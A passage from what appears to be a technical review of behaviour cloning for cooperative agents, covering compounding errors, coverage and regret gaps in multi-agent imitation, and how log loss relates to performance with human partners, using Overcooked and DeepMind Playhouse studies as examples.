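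DAgger would help little with the doorway as first described. Clone A's team is jammed for about 292 of its 400 steps, so nearly three quarters of the questions would be about states where no answer helps. Only 0.3 per cent of the new examples would be doorway meetings. The questions are more useful if people and the clone can both clear a jam in five steps. Clone A is then jammed on about 4 per cent of steps, compared with 0.5 per cent for people, so its games give many more chances to ask how to clear a jam.

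Spencer and colleagues consider live questioning impractical in many settings, because the demonstrator has to choose actions quickly without controlling what happens next. In a two-player game, each round also needs a partner for the half-trained clone. The demonstrator could label a replay afterwards, but that means answering 400 questions per game, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. In the worst case, the number of rounds in the theory grows roughly with uH, which is 2,000 for a five-step jam. The guarantee also assumes a fixed partner. A human partner who learns to stay clear of the clone at the doorway changes which states come up, and an answer that suits one partner's conventions may be wrong for another's.

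Foster and colleagues show that when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy, DAgger can in general improve little on behaviour cloning. Viano and colleagues find that labels in the learner's own states can help when the learner can't represent that policy. Their method, OVI, collects such labels, but its network needs to represent only the demonstrator's Q, not the whole policy. In the doorway game, the network could ignore how the demonstrator chooses between equally good actions. When they trained networks smaller than the demonstrator's on standard control tasks, OVI earned more reward than behaviour cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that didn't query the demonstrator. The advantage was largest for the smallest networks. They also prove that recordings alone do not give this benefit in general.

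OVI is designed to match the demonstrator's return, so it could suit a teammate but not a human proxy, which has to keep the habits that OVI may drop. Its guarantee also requires many questions, and the number grows with the fifth power of the game's length.

Mistakes by the demonstrator are another reason for the learner to ask questions. Sriraman and colleagues trained language models to add 31 numbers modulo 7, a task in which one wrong intermediate sum can make the final answer wrong. When they corrupted the teacher's output with probability 0.2, their question-asking method strongly outperformed cloning. The two methods performed similarly when the teacher's output was not corrupted.

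### Clones that copy their own last action

Some errors persist because the clone's past actions affect its next input. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car learning to stop at a yellow light. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the previous action almost always predicts the next one. If a driver changes pedal on 2 steps in 100, a clone that repeats the last action is right on 98 per cent of recorded steps. On the road, once that clone brakes by mistake, it keeps braking because it only repeats its last action. The same feedback may contribute to cloned cooks getting stuck in Overcooked.

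This complicates the case for giving a clone memory, because a clone that sees its own past moves can easily predict the next one without reacting to the kitchen. De Haan and colleagues had attributed such failures to confusion about what causes the demonstrator's actions. Spencer and colleagues disagree, because the learner in those experiments observed all the relevant variables, so cloning would find the right rule given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible policy. They blame limited data or a limited policy, which leaves errors that the feedback then magnifies. On that view, removing the history of past moves is the wrong remedy when people do rely on it.

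Spencer and colleagues also study when recordings are enough, without further queries to the demonstrator. If the clone visits no state more than C times as often as people do, cloning loses at most HCuε, even if the policy cannot represent the demonstrator. If the clone reaches states that people never visit, C is infinite. Spencer and colleagues conclude that only repeated access to the demonstrator can then prevent the loss from growing with H² in the worst case.

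For finite C, they propose running the clone in a simulator, estimating how much more often it visits each recorded state than people do, and multiplying the loss on that state by this ratio. Repeating this as the clone changes removes C from the bound if the ratios are accurate. At the doorway, however, the correction would lower the weight on clone A's worst error, because its team jams so early that it has only a third as many meetings per game as people do. The problem there is how much damage an error does, and the correction leaves u in the bound.

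Spencer and colleagues found little compounding of errors in the usual benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations by a trained agent, their clones scored 4,605 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, against the demonstrator's 4,487, and 5,349 against 5,496 on the walking task Walker2d. The clones fell far short only on Ant, a four-legged walker, where they scored 3,353 against 4,186, with wide variation. They take this as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, since the demonstrators were neural networks that a clone could represent.

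In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) used 50 human demonstrations for each of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks. They found that what a person saw about ten steps earlier predicted their action better than what they saw at the time. Clones that acted on such old observations succeeded at least as often as clones that used *action chunking*, the common practice of predicting several actions and carrying them out without looking again. They attribute part of the benefit to people's delayed reactions and part to reduced compounding of errors, since a policy that acts on an old observation cannot respond at once to its own latest error. It also cannot respond at once to a partner, so a cook who works from a ten-step-old view of the doorway may walk into someone.

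### Driving and robotics

Compounding can be much worse with continuous actions, such as steering angles, than with the small sets of actions in Overcooked and Hanabi. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a clone's error when acting on its own can exceed its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows exponentially with H. With discrete actions, the factor grows at most polynomially. Their result covers systems in which disturbances die out by themselves, as long as the clone's action is a smooth function of the current state, with or without random noise of a fixed kind. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart using the recordings. Corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other, so however the learner imitates the demonstrator, it risks magnifying its own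 small errors.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, treat stability, the tendency of disturbances to fade, as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. They prove that action chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without any feedback. If it is stable only while the demonstrator is in control, they add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data show how the demonstrator corrects small deviations. On HalfCheetah, adding enough noise worked as well as repeatedly querying the demonstrator.

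Similarly, a cooking game could occasionally replace a person's move and record how they recover. People would only have to play, without answering questions. But an unlucky replacement at the doorway would end the game, so this works only for mistakes that people can undo.

The same prediction error can also have different consequences in different machines. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose policy sends target positions to a low-level controller. Its bound on failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by how strongly the controller amplifies errors, so the controller settings with the lowest validation loss can be the wrong choice. The bound is tightest for soft, heavily damped controllers and loosest for stiff, lightly damped ones.

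### Nearly the same loss, very different returns

A clone that matches people everywhere gives way at the doorway with probability 0.9. If a training update lowers that probability to 0.7, the average log loss rises only from 0.325 to 0.326, but the team's productive steps fall from 330 to 233.

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reports swings of this kind in real training runs. The researchers cloned a trained agent on Walker2d from 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. To make the problem easy, they used a deterministic demonstrator and a network that could represent it. The cloning loss on held-out data fell smoothly, but the return swung sharply throughout training, even between consecutive updates. When they changed the network's weights by tiny amounts in two directions around one good checkpoint, the loss again varied smoothly while the return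 was erratic.

Neither larger networks nor standard regularization fixed the problem, and it persisted even when every update used fresh demonstrations. Block and colleagues trace it to *stochastic gradient descent*, which estimates each update from a small random batch of data. The resulting noise hardly affects a single prediction, but its effect grows over a long run because the clone's actions change its surroundings, which then influence its next actions. They illustrate this with a "cliff", where the loss rises gently as the weights move away from their ideal values but the return collapses beyond a certain distance. Both a walking robot close to overbalancing and a team at a doorway face such a cliff.

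Larger batches and a sharply falling learning rate reduced the swings but made training slower. A running average of the weights worked better. After each update, the averaged weights move a small fraction γ towards the current ones:

$$\tilde\theta\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta+\gamma\,\theta.$$

This greatly reduced the swings in return and did not hurt performance in any of the control experiments. It is an easy precaution to take when training a clone with any training loss.

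These experiments had one agent and continuous actions, so they do not show how large the swings are in team games. Block and colleagues found a similar effect with discrete outputs, in a language model trained on children's stories. After a single update that barely changed the loss, the model's continuation of a story went from a boy and his dog fighting over a ball to the two sharing it. Choosing a checkpoint for team play by its loss therefore leaves a good deal to luck. Testing the checkpoints in play, including from rare situations such as the doorway, is more informative.

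### When rare errors are harmless

If each jam clears after five steps, clone A's team gets about 383 productive steps, clone B's 396 and people's 398. The log losses are almost unchanged, but A's flaw now wastes 15 steps instead of 222. This assumes that someone on the team clears the jam, whereas recoverability guarantees only that the demonstrator could. People jam about 40 times in 100 recorded games, which may be too few examples for a clone to learn how to clear a jam, but a capable partner can sometimes back away and let the clone through.

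An error also does little harm if the situation comes up in few games, like the opening that occurred once in 10,000 games. The doorway is dangerous because it accounts for few decisions but comes up in many games. Errors late in a game do less harm because less time remains, so a jam 20 steps from the end wastes at most 20 steps.

Finally, varied recordings can protect a clone. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning with continuous actions avoids severe compounding errors if the demonstrator corrects disturbances and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. In a kitchen, such recordings would include bumps, wrong turns and awkward meetings, and show how people got out of them. Discarding clumsy games to get a cleaner dataset could remove those examples.

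## What happens when the partner leads play to situations the data never show?

Recordings can be varied enough to protect a clone from its own mistakes and still show only one kind of partner. Suppose two cooks need each other to make soup. One has the onions and dishes, the other has the pot and the serving counter, and they pass everything across a worktop between them. In every recorded game, the first cook puts the onions at the left end of the worktop. A clone of the second cook waits there, copies people exactly in every recorded state, and earns 200 points, as people do. If a new partner puts the onions at the right end, a person would walk over and take them, but the clone has no example of this. If it keeps waiting at the left end, the team scores zero.

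An agent that works alone and copies its demonstrator exactly only reaches states that the demonstrator reaches, so it doesn't matter what it would do in other states. In a team, the partner also affects which states the agent reaches. Suppose the recorded games never show onions at the right end. Two clones that differ only in that situation then have the same log loss, however many games are recorded. With a new partner who leads play there, one clone may work well while the other is useless.

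*Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) reports this kind of failure in Overcooked, where clones served as test partners for agents that adapt to whoever they play with. Rewards were generally poor because the clones "struggle at novel states", which came up often.

Agents trained by self-play have a similar weakness. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), they scored much lower with agents from other training runs than with their own copies in all but two of the original kitchens. Starting the training games from more varied states almost closed the gap in the kitchen where neither cook can deliver alone. *OvercookedV2* attributes most of the problem to poor coverage of states, since most of these kitchens offer few competing conventions. However, self-play agents can learn from the reward what to do in a new starting state, whereas a clone has no recorded action to copy there.

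### Value gap and regret gap

Tang and colleagues study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends an action to each of several agents. The mediator learns by imitating an earlier mediator's recommendations, and the agents are free to ignore its own. Whether the imitation is good enough therefore depends on whether the agents follow what it recommends.

Let π* be the demonstrators' joint policy, which covers all the agents, and π the learned one. Write J_i(π) for agent i's return when everyone follows π. The *value gap* is the difference in return between demonstrator and learner when every agent behaves as expected, for the agent that loses most:

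$$\max_i\,\big[J_i(\pi^*)-J_i(\pi)\big].$$

Now let one agent i change its moves according to some rule φ while the others carry on, and call the result π_φ. The *regret* of π is the most that any agent could gain in this way:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\max_i\max_{\varphi}\,\big[J_i(\pi_\varphi)-J_i(\pi)\big].$$

The *regret gap*, R(π) − R(π*), is how much more an agent could gain by deviating from the learned joint policy than from the demonstrators' policy. If the demonstrators play an equilibrium, their regret is zero, so a small regret gap means the learned policy is also close to an equilibrium.

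For an agent on its own, the two gaps are equal. The best deviation from any policy is simply the optimal policy, so its return cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. With several agents, the gain from a deviation splits into three parts:

$$J_i(\pi_\varphi)-J_i(\pi)=\underbrace{J_i(\pi_\varphi)-J_i(\pi^*_\varphi)}_{\text{response to the deviation}}+\underbrace{J_i(\pi^*_\varphi)-J_i(\pi^*)}_{\text{demonstrators' regret}}+\underbrace{J_i(\pi^*)-J_i(\pi)}_{\text{value gap}}.$$

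Cloning the joint policy controls the value gap about as well with several agents as with one. No training method can change the demonstrators' regret. Having several agents adds the response to the deviation, which compares how the learner and the demonstrators continue after the same unexpected move, possibly in states the demonstrators never reached.

A small regret gap for one particular reward function does not guarantee a small value gap either. Suppose one convention earns a team 2 points and another earns 1. A pair that settles on the worse convention has no regret, because neither partner gains by changing alone, but it earns 1 point instead of 2. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap is the stricter test only if it is zero for every possible reward function and every possible deviation.

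### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues prove that a learner can match the demonstrators in every state they visit and still have a regret gap that grows in proportion to the length of the game. In their example, two agents share a reward, and each has three actions. At the start, the game moves to a special state only if agent 1 plays action 2 and agent 2 plays action 1. In the special state, the same combination leads to a path that gives a reward of 1 per step. Every other combination, in either state, leads to a path that gives no reward.

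The demonstrators both play action 1 at the start, so they never reach the special state, where both would have played action 3, and they earn nothing. The learner copies them exactly on the path they take, but in the special state it has both agents play action 1. Suppose agent 1 switches to playing action 2 in both states. If agent 2 follows the demonstrators' policy, it plays action 3 in the special state and agent 1 earns nothing. If agent 2 follows the learner's policy, it plays action 1 there and agent 1 earns H − 2 points, or 398 in a 400-step game. The regret gap is therefore 398, although the value gap is zero and more recordings of the demonstrators would not distinguish the two policies.

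This is a failure for a mediator among self-interested agents, because an agent has a strong reason to disobey. A team benefits, however, because the reward is shared and both partners gain 398 points. A partner who tries something new does better with this clone than with the demonstrator it copies.

The worktop example has the opposite pattern. If 200 points is the most the kitchen allows, the new partner gains nothing by putting onions at the right end, whether a person or the clone is waiting for them. The regret gap is zero, yet the team loses all 200 points. A *negative* response to the deviation, here −200, hurts the team, but the regret gap omits it because it measures only what a deviating agent could gain. The regret gap is therefore the wrong target for a cooperative agent. The decomposition is still useful because it shows that what matters is how the clone's response to an unusual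 partner compares with the demonstrator's.

### How rare states enter the bounds

*Coverage* is how well the demonstrations include the states that will matter later. Tang and colleagues measure it by β, the smallest share of the demonstrators' steps that any state takes up. Let ε be the clone's average error on the demonstrators' states, and let u be the recoverability bound, which now has to hold whichever way one agent deviates. Apart from a constant factor, the regret gap of a clone is then at most

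$$\frac{\epsilon\,u\,H}{\beta}.$$

Dividing by β is necessary because the average error can be small even when the error in a rare state is large, as it was at the doorway, and a partner who keeps returning to that state can make the clone wrong much of the time.

In the earlier 400-step game, where each mistake loses at most 5 steps and the clone errs on 0.25 per cent of decisions, the bound was 5 steps. With β = 0.001 it becomes 5,000 steps, which is useless for a 400-step game. Bringing it back to 5 would require the clone to err at most once in 400,000 decisions, or once in 1,000 games. Even 0.001 is generous, because the shares of all the states add up to 1, so β must be below 0.001 in any game with more than 1,000 states. In a kitchen with ten free squares, the positions and directions of two cooks already give 1,440 combinations.

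Tang and colleagues also construct a game in which cloning does this badly, so a better proof could not remove β from the bound. Practice in a simulator does not remove it either, since they get the same bound for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains a policy on it. Results differ somewhat for mean-field games, which model very large crowds. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) derives a bound on exploitability that grows exponentially with game length for cloning but only polynomially for adversarial imitation, which matches the demonstrators' overall pattern of states and actions.

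Two algorithms by Tang and colleagues have the bound εuH, without β. *MALICE* uses only recordings, along with a simulator to estimate how often states occur. It extends the reweighting method of Spencer and colleagues to partners who deviate. If π̂ is the current version of the learner and d(s) is the share of steps spent in state s, the next version minimises

$$\ell_{\text{MALICE}}(\pi)=\max_{i,\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}}\left[\frac{d^{\hat\pi_\varphi}(s)}{d^{\pi^*}(s)}\;\ell\big(\pi^*(s),\pi(s)\big)\right].$$

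The term inside the brackets is an ordinary imitation loss ℓ for one state, multiplied by how much more often that state occurs when the learner plays and one agent deviates than in the recorded games. The maximum selects the deviation that gives the learner the largest loss. Training repeats this, adding each round's loss to those from earlier rounds. If a deviation raises a state's share from 0.1 to 20 per cent of steps, each recorded decision in that state counts 200 times. A hundred games contain only about 40 of these decisions, so a fifth of the loss for that deviation would depend on 40 examples. Like the single-agent method, MALICE fails if people never visited the state.

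*BLADES* extends DAgger and needs a demonstrator who can answer questions. It plays out each deviation, asks what the demonstrator would do in the states that result, and minimises

$$\ell_{\text{BLADES}}(\pi)=\max_{i,\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\hat\pi_\varphi}}\Big[\ell\big(\pi^*(s),\pi(s)\big)\Big].$$

When the recordings cover every state, the two losses are equal in value, because MALICE's weights convert one average into the other, but they take the correct actions from different sources.

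The bounds εuH and εuH/β can't be compared directly because ε means something different in each. Suppose a clone is always wrong in a state that makes up 0.1 per cent of recorded steps and perfect everywhere else. Its ε on the recordings is 0.001. For MALICE or BLADES, a partner who spends 20 per cent of the game in that state makes ε at least 0.2, and the bound becomes 400 steps, which is the whole game. The new losses give this clone no better guarantee, but they allow training to detect and reduce the error.

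The proofs limit the size of the response to the deviation in both directions. They therefore also limit how much worse a team does when an unusual partner is paired with the clone instead of the demonstrator. This part of the theory carries over to cooperative tasks such as working in a kitchen.

### Which states need to be covered

Requiring every state to appear in the recordings is excessive, because some states would never come up with any sensible partner. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, use a narrower condition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the recordings show π* playing with μ*, and μ′ is a best response to the clone of π*. Their *deviation concentrability coefficient* depends on the largest value, over all states, of

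$$\frac{d^{\,\pi^*,\mu'}(s)}{d^{\,\pi^*,\mu^*}(s)}.$$

The coefficient C is the sum of two ratios, one for each player. Each ratio is how much more often a state occurs when the demonstrator in that role meets the new opponent instead of the recorded one. The bound on the clone's *exploitability*, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses, is proportional to C/√N for N recorded games. If C doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many games.

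Freihaut, Viano and colleagues prove that if C is infinite, recordings may not be enough, however many there are, even if the learner knows exactly how the game works. In the example by Tang and colleagues, that knowledge would solve the problem, because the learner could steer play back to familiar states. An Overcooked agent with a simulator could sometimes do the same, for instance by moving the onions back to where it knows how to use them. In the harder example by Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, the learner cannot return to familiar states because every combination of actions leads somewhere different.

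The follow-up paper by Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, uses a three-state example to show that covering sensible deviations is still not enough. At the start, agent 2 chooses between a state worth nothing to either agent and a state where the two play a version of matching pennies that favours agent 1. A rational agent 2 avoids matching pennies, so the data never show how agent 1 plays it. The clone of agent 1 therefore has no examples to copy in that state, and an agent 2 that goes there anyway can beat it, even though the same move would be irrational against the demonstrator.

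The relevant coefficient is therefore C_max, which covers best responses to every possible policy. In the worst case, any method that uses only recordings needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² games to reach exploitability ε. Behaviour cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε², so its dependence on ε is the best possible. Another loss might improve the dependence on C_max, but no loss can recover what the demonstrators would have done in states they never reached.

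Human partners make irrational moves because they are tired, distracted or new to the game, not because they want to exploit the clone. These moves can still lead to the same neglected states.

### Collecting the missing answers

Three algorithms by the same research group avoid the coefficient by asking the demonstrator for actions in new states. They need far less computation than MALICE and BLADES, which check every possible deviation. With ten states and six actions, there are over 60 million ways just to assign one action to each state.

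| Method | Who plays while the method collects answers | Loss | Growth in answers when the target exploitability halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | The clone and its best response | Squared error | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | The clone and a partner trained to find its errors | Squared error | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | The demonstrator and a partner trained to explore | Log loss | 4 times |

MAIL-BRO relies on a separate procedure to compute the best response to the current clone, but MURMAIL does not. It uses reinforcement learning to train a partner whose reward in each state is the squared distance between the clone's action probabilities and the demonstrator's. This partner leads play to the states where the clone is most wrong, and the demonstrator's answers in those states correct the clone.

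The choice of squared error has a practical reason. The demonstrator's probabilities are unknown, but two independent answers A and A′ in the same state give an estimate of the squared distance that is right on average:

$$\mathbf{1}[A=A']-2\,\pi(A\mid s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2.$$

If the demonstrator goes left nine times in ten and the clone half the time, the three parts average 0.82, −1 and 0.5, which sum to the true squared distance of 0.32. The KL divergence contains the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability, which a pair of answers cannot estimate in the same way. The method works less well with people, who are likely to repeat their first answer if asked the same question twice.

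MAIL-WARM changes the training data rather than the loss. One player follows the demonstrator's policy while the other learns to reach each state at each step of the game. The algorithm records the demonstrator's actions along the way, repeats the process with the roles swapped, and then trains both clones with ordinary log loss. In a small grid where two agents race to a goal, clones trained on equilibrium play remained exploitable however much data they had. The exploitability of MAIL-WARM and MURMAIL fell as they queried the demonstrator more, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL. MAIL-WARM's guarantee contains the seventh power of the game's length, which is about 10^18 for 400 steps, so it cannot be used to estimate how much data a cooking game would take.

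A researcher could easily adapt the idea, though, by pairing people with deliberately odd partners, such as one that puts onions at the right end. The researcher would then record how people respond and fit a clone to that data with log loss.

### Generalising to states that resemble the recorded ones

These results treat each state as unrelated to the others, but a neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, analyse this for *linear Markov games*, where a fixed list of features describes each state and action, and the rewards and transitions facing each player are linear in those features when the other player follows the demonstrator's policy. Coverage then depends on combinations of features, so a state missing from the recordings does no harm if its features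 resemble those of recorded states.

If the features described where the onions are relative to the cook, for example, the right end of the worktop might resemble positions in the recordings. But good features are hard to design. In the grid race, cloning failed both with a separate feature for every state and action and with hand-made features based on relative positions, but succeeded with features from a neural network. All three sets of features fitted the recordings perfectly, so it was impossible to tell from the training loss which would generalise.

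The same paper combines exploration with cloning for neural networks and tests the result on Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win. The plain clone and the exploring version both learned by imitating a perfect solver. Against an approximate best response, the plain clone won none of its games as first player and the exploring version won 21 per cent. Against solvers weakened by five different levels of noise, the plain clone won between 0 and 54 per cent and the exploring version between 32 and 97 per cent. A perfect player would have won every game. The clone's poor results against the noisier solvers matter most for teamwork, because they mean an opponent can beat a clone just by playing unusual moves, without trying to exploit it.

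### When a small cloning error is enough

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, look for games in which a low cloning error guarantees low exploitability. They study endless games in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the effective length is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps if γ is 0.99. To calculate the cloning error ε, they sum the differences in action probabilities at each state, then average over the states the demonstrators visit.

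The simplest case is a *dominant strategy*, a policy that is best whatever the others do. If each of n demonstrators plays one, exploitability is at most

$$\frac{2n\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two players, γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.0001, the bound is 4 points out of a possible 200. It needs no coverage condition because an error in one clone never changes what is best for the other player. This is seldom true in cooperative tasks. Cooks, for example, need to coordinate mainly because each one's best policy depends on their partner.

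Bergerault and colleagues therefore allow the best response to change by a limited amount. If a cloning error of ε can change it by at most δ(ε), also averaged over the demonstrators' states, they add δ(ε) to the 2nε in the formula. Take the task in which two agents must choose the same square out of two, and suppose the demonstrators' convention is always to choose the left one. As long as a clone goes left more than half the time, left remains the best response, so δ is zero for any error below 1.

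In longer games, δ can jump to its maximum at the slightest error, even when the recordings cover every state. Bergerault and colleagues show this with a game in which an important state comes after a long delay and so contributes almost nothing to the average. A clone that errs only in that state has a tiny ε but completely changes the other player's best policy. Such cases are also hard to check for by computation. Even in a fully known two-player one-shot game, finding the lowest exploitability compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium, for which no efficient general method is known.

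### Partners who share the goal

All these guarantees concern a worst case, and most assume that the demonstrators play an equilibrium. But a human teammate is not looking for the clone's weakest point, and recorded people do not play perfectly. Averaging over the partners an agent is likely to meet is more natural, and the proof by Tang and colleagues allows it. With any one partner, the team loses at most uH times the clone's error in the states that the two reach, and averaging over partners averages this bound. BLADES could then sample a few dozen realistic habits instead of millions of deviations. However, an average can hide failure with a rare partner. If one person in 20 puts onions at the right end, the clone from the worktop example scores 190 points on average but is useless to that person.

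Bergerault and colleagues give an example of imitation failing in a fully cooperative game. Two players share every reward and move among three states, with two actions each. The demonstrators always choose the same action as each other, spend a third of their time in each state, and earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step. The learned pair match these state frequencies exactly, but they always choose different actions from each other and lose 1 point per step. Both partners therefore do far worse than the demonstrators, even though the recordings cover every state.

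The flaw comes from matching states without matching actions. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a learner that matches both recovers the demonstrators' policy exactly, provided the demonstrators visit every state. Log loss avoids this flaw because it fits the actions, but methods that imitate only the sequence of states do not. When rewards are shared, a clone is exploitable if its partner can increase the reward for both by acting differently. In the example, either player could do this by switching to the matching action.

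People adapt to their partners, which can reduce how much an agent has to learn from recordings. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) considers two players, each with private preferences, who repeat a simple game many times. An adaptive partner may react to everything that has happened so far. If each player has two actions, there are 1,024 possible histories after five rounds and about a trillion after 20, so the data needed for pure imitation grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

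Loftin and colleagues make two assumptions about the population that the agent learns from. Each member does almost as well as it could have done with any single fixed action against the same partner, and any two members reach an outcome about as good as some efficient equilibrium. The agent still needs data to cooperate, because the population may rely on arbitrary conventions, but it no longer has to copy a whole game. It imitates a member until its play with the partner is close to an efficient outcome, then commits to its part in that outcome. The partner then does best by continuing to cooperate or moving to something even better for itself. The agent is judged by *altruistic regret*, which is how far the partner falls short of what it would get in the efficient equilibrium it likes least.

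This takes far fewer recordings than pure imitation, but it relies on the partner to notice what the agent is doing and adjust in time. A person who puts onions at the right end out of habit may adjust after one wasted trip, or may take most of a 400-step game to do it.

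## Do policies with lower log loss work better with people?

In theory, a clone with a lower log loss can be a much worse partner. Few studies have checked how often this happens with real people. The most direct evidence comes from DeepMind researchers, who cloned many agents from recordings of people and had other people play with them. Agents with lower log loss tended to get better ratings, but log loss predicted ratings only loosely. Studies of cooking games, house building and robot arms help explain why.

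### Ratings from people who played with the agents

The DeepMind experiments took place in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house with furniture and toys. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team trained solvers on nearly three years' worth of play between people. Training minimized the log loss on recorded movements and words, plus a second loss for telling whether an image and a sentence came from the same recording. Human setters judged that the main agent, MIA, succeeded in over 70 per cent of its interactions, about three quarters of the rate for human solvers.

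The team reports that heavily overfitted models, which fit the training recordings far better than new ones, could do better with people. Some changes to the network, which the paper does not list, improved log probability (log loss with the sign reversed) but made the agent's behaviour worse. The team also tested early stopping, a common precaution against overfitting. In every case, people rated the agents worse when training stopped at the lowest loss on held-out recordings than when it continued. Larger models also earned better ratings than smaller ones, although their held-out loss was about the same.

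That held-out loss combined several parts. As the agents overfitted, the loss on words and the image-matching loss rose, while the loss on movements stayed nearly flat. The result is therefore a reason for caution about choosing an agent by its total loss, but it is weaker evidence about log loss on movements alone.

The team's follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), compares each agent's log probability on held-out recordings with its success rate in live sessions, using about 2,200 five-minute sessions per agent. The rank correlation across agents was 0.46. The reported p-value implies about 19 agents, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.75.

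Many of the better agents had almost the same log probability, close to the best that any agent achieved, so the measure was useful mainly for spotting poor agents. The live ratings probably also understated the differences between agents, because people gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker ones.

### A test that starts from recorded situations

The DeepMind team built the *Standardised Test Suite* as a cheaper substitute for live sessions. It uses 160 situations from recordings kept out of training, ten in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering questions about them. For each situation, the simulator replays the recording up to a chosen moment, for example just after the setter has asked for a ball from the shelf. The agent then takes over for a fixed time, and a person watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or failure. Each agent attempts every situation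 ten times and so receives 1,600 marks.

The share of successes had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the live ratings. The correlation was 0.64 for scripted tasks, in which a program checks whether the agent did what it was told. The suite took less than a sixth as much human time as live sessions. Unlike log loss, it measures closed-loop performance, and each situation requires the agent to do something a person asked for.

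However, the suite has a serious gap as a test of teamwork, because it cannot test a conversation or the handing over of an object. The setter does nothing once the agent takes over, since the setter's recorded moves may make no sense after the agent has done something different. A similar test in the kitchen with the doorway could start just before two cooks meet, but it would need a partner who reacts. The researchers also could not check their best-scoring agent's score against live ratings, because the agent was too large to run in real time.

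### Doing nothing is easy to predict

People in the Playhouse recordings were idle 69 per cent of the time on average. Log loss weights all steps equally, so an agent can lower its average loss by predicting idleness better, without learning anything about the task.

Overcooked has the same problem. The game runs faster than people can make useful moves, and they choose "wait" on roughly half of all steps. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) built three simulated cooks to imitate people. Each plans a route to its next task and follows it, but sometimes waits. Two also make random errors in choosing tasks and moves. The researchers fitted each cook to a different feature of the human recordings.

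| Feature used for fitting | Probability of waiting | Cross-entropy on human moves | Share of human reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent waiting | 0.50 | 1.62 | 0.631 |
| Individual moves | 0.45 | 1.81 | 0.318 |
| Reward | 0.04 | 3.19 | 0.805 |

The cook that predicted people worst came closest to matching their reward. An even guess among the six actions has a loss of 1.79, so two of these cooks predicted people no better than guessing. The third cook's low probability of waiting explains much of its loss, since giving "wait" a probability of 0.04 produces a loss of 3.2 each time a person waits. Three cooks are too few to show a general pattern. The second cook was meant to have the lowest cross-entropy but did worse than the first, a simpler version of it, so the fitting was also imperfect.

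Yang and colleagues then used the first cook as a stand-in for a person. They recorded it playing with a copy of itself in 40 kitchens and trained clones on its moves with ordinary log loss. One clone started from random weights. A second started from the weights of a self-play agent that had practised in a huge variety of kitchens, on the theory that people play more like an expert than like a random policy. A third also started from the self-play agent's weights, but training changed only its last layer.

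In five test kitchens, the three clones had losses of 1.60, 1.70 and 1.61. The first clone had the lowest loss but delivered no soups when it played with a copy of itself. The other two earned rewards much closer to the simulated person's. When the researchers separated the waiting steps from the rest, they found that the first clone gave waiting too high a probability. A policy that ignores the kitchen, waits half the time and otherwise picks one of the other five actions at random would have a loss of about 1.50 on the simulated person's moves. This is lower than all three clones' losses, so a clone can reach losses like these without being able to cook.

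A real robot arm failed in a similar way. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four types of imitation policy to put a ball in a basket, then compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts. None of the policies was trained with log loss, and the arm had no partner. With 200 demonstrations, ranking the policies from lowest to highest error almost matched ranking them from least to most successful. The policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, because the arm almost never left its resting position.

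The human demonstrators often paused before first moving, so staying still was the correct prediction during those pauses. They always moved eventually, so no held-out recording could include an arm that never starts. After Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The ranking was reversed partly because Cowling measured the policies' errors over different lengths of time. But for SmolVLA, a policy whose arm failed to start in 47 per cent of attempts, lower error was a good predictor of success among the attempts in which the arm did move (rank correlation −0.81).

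### Overconfident clones

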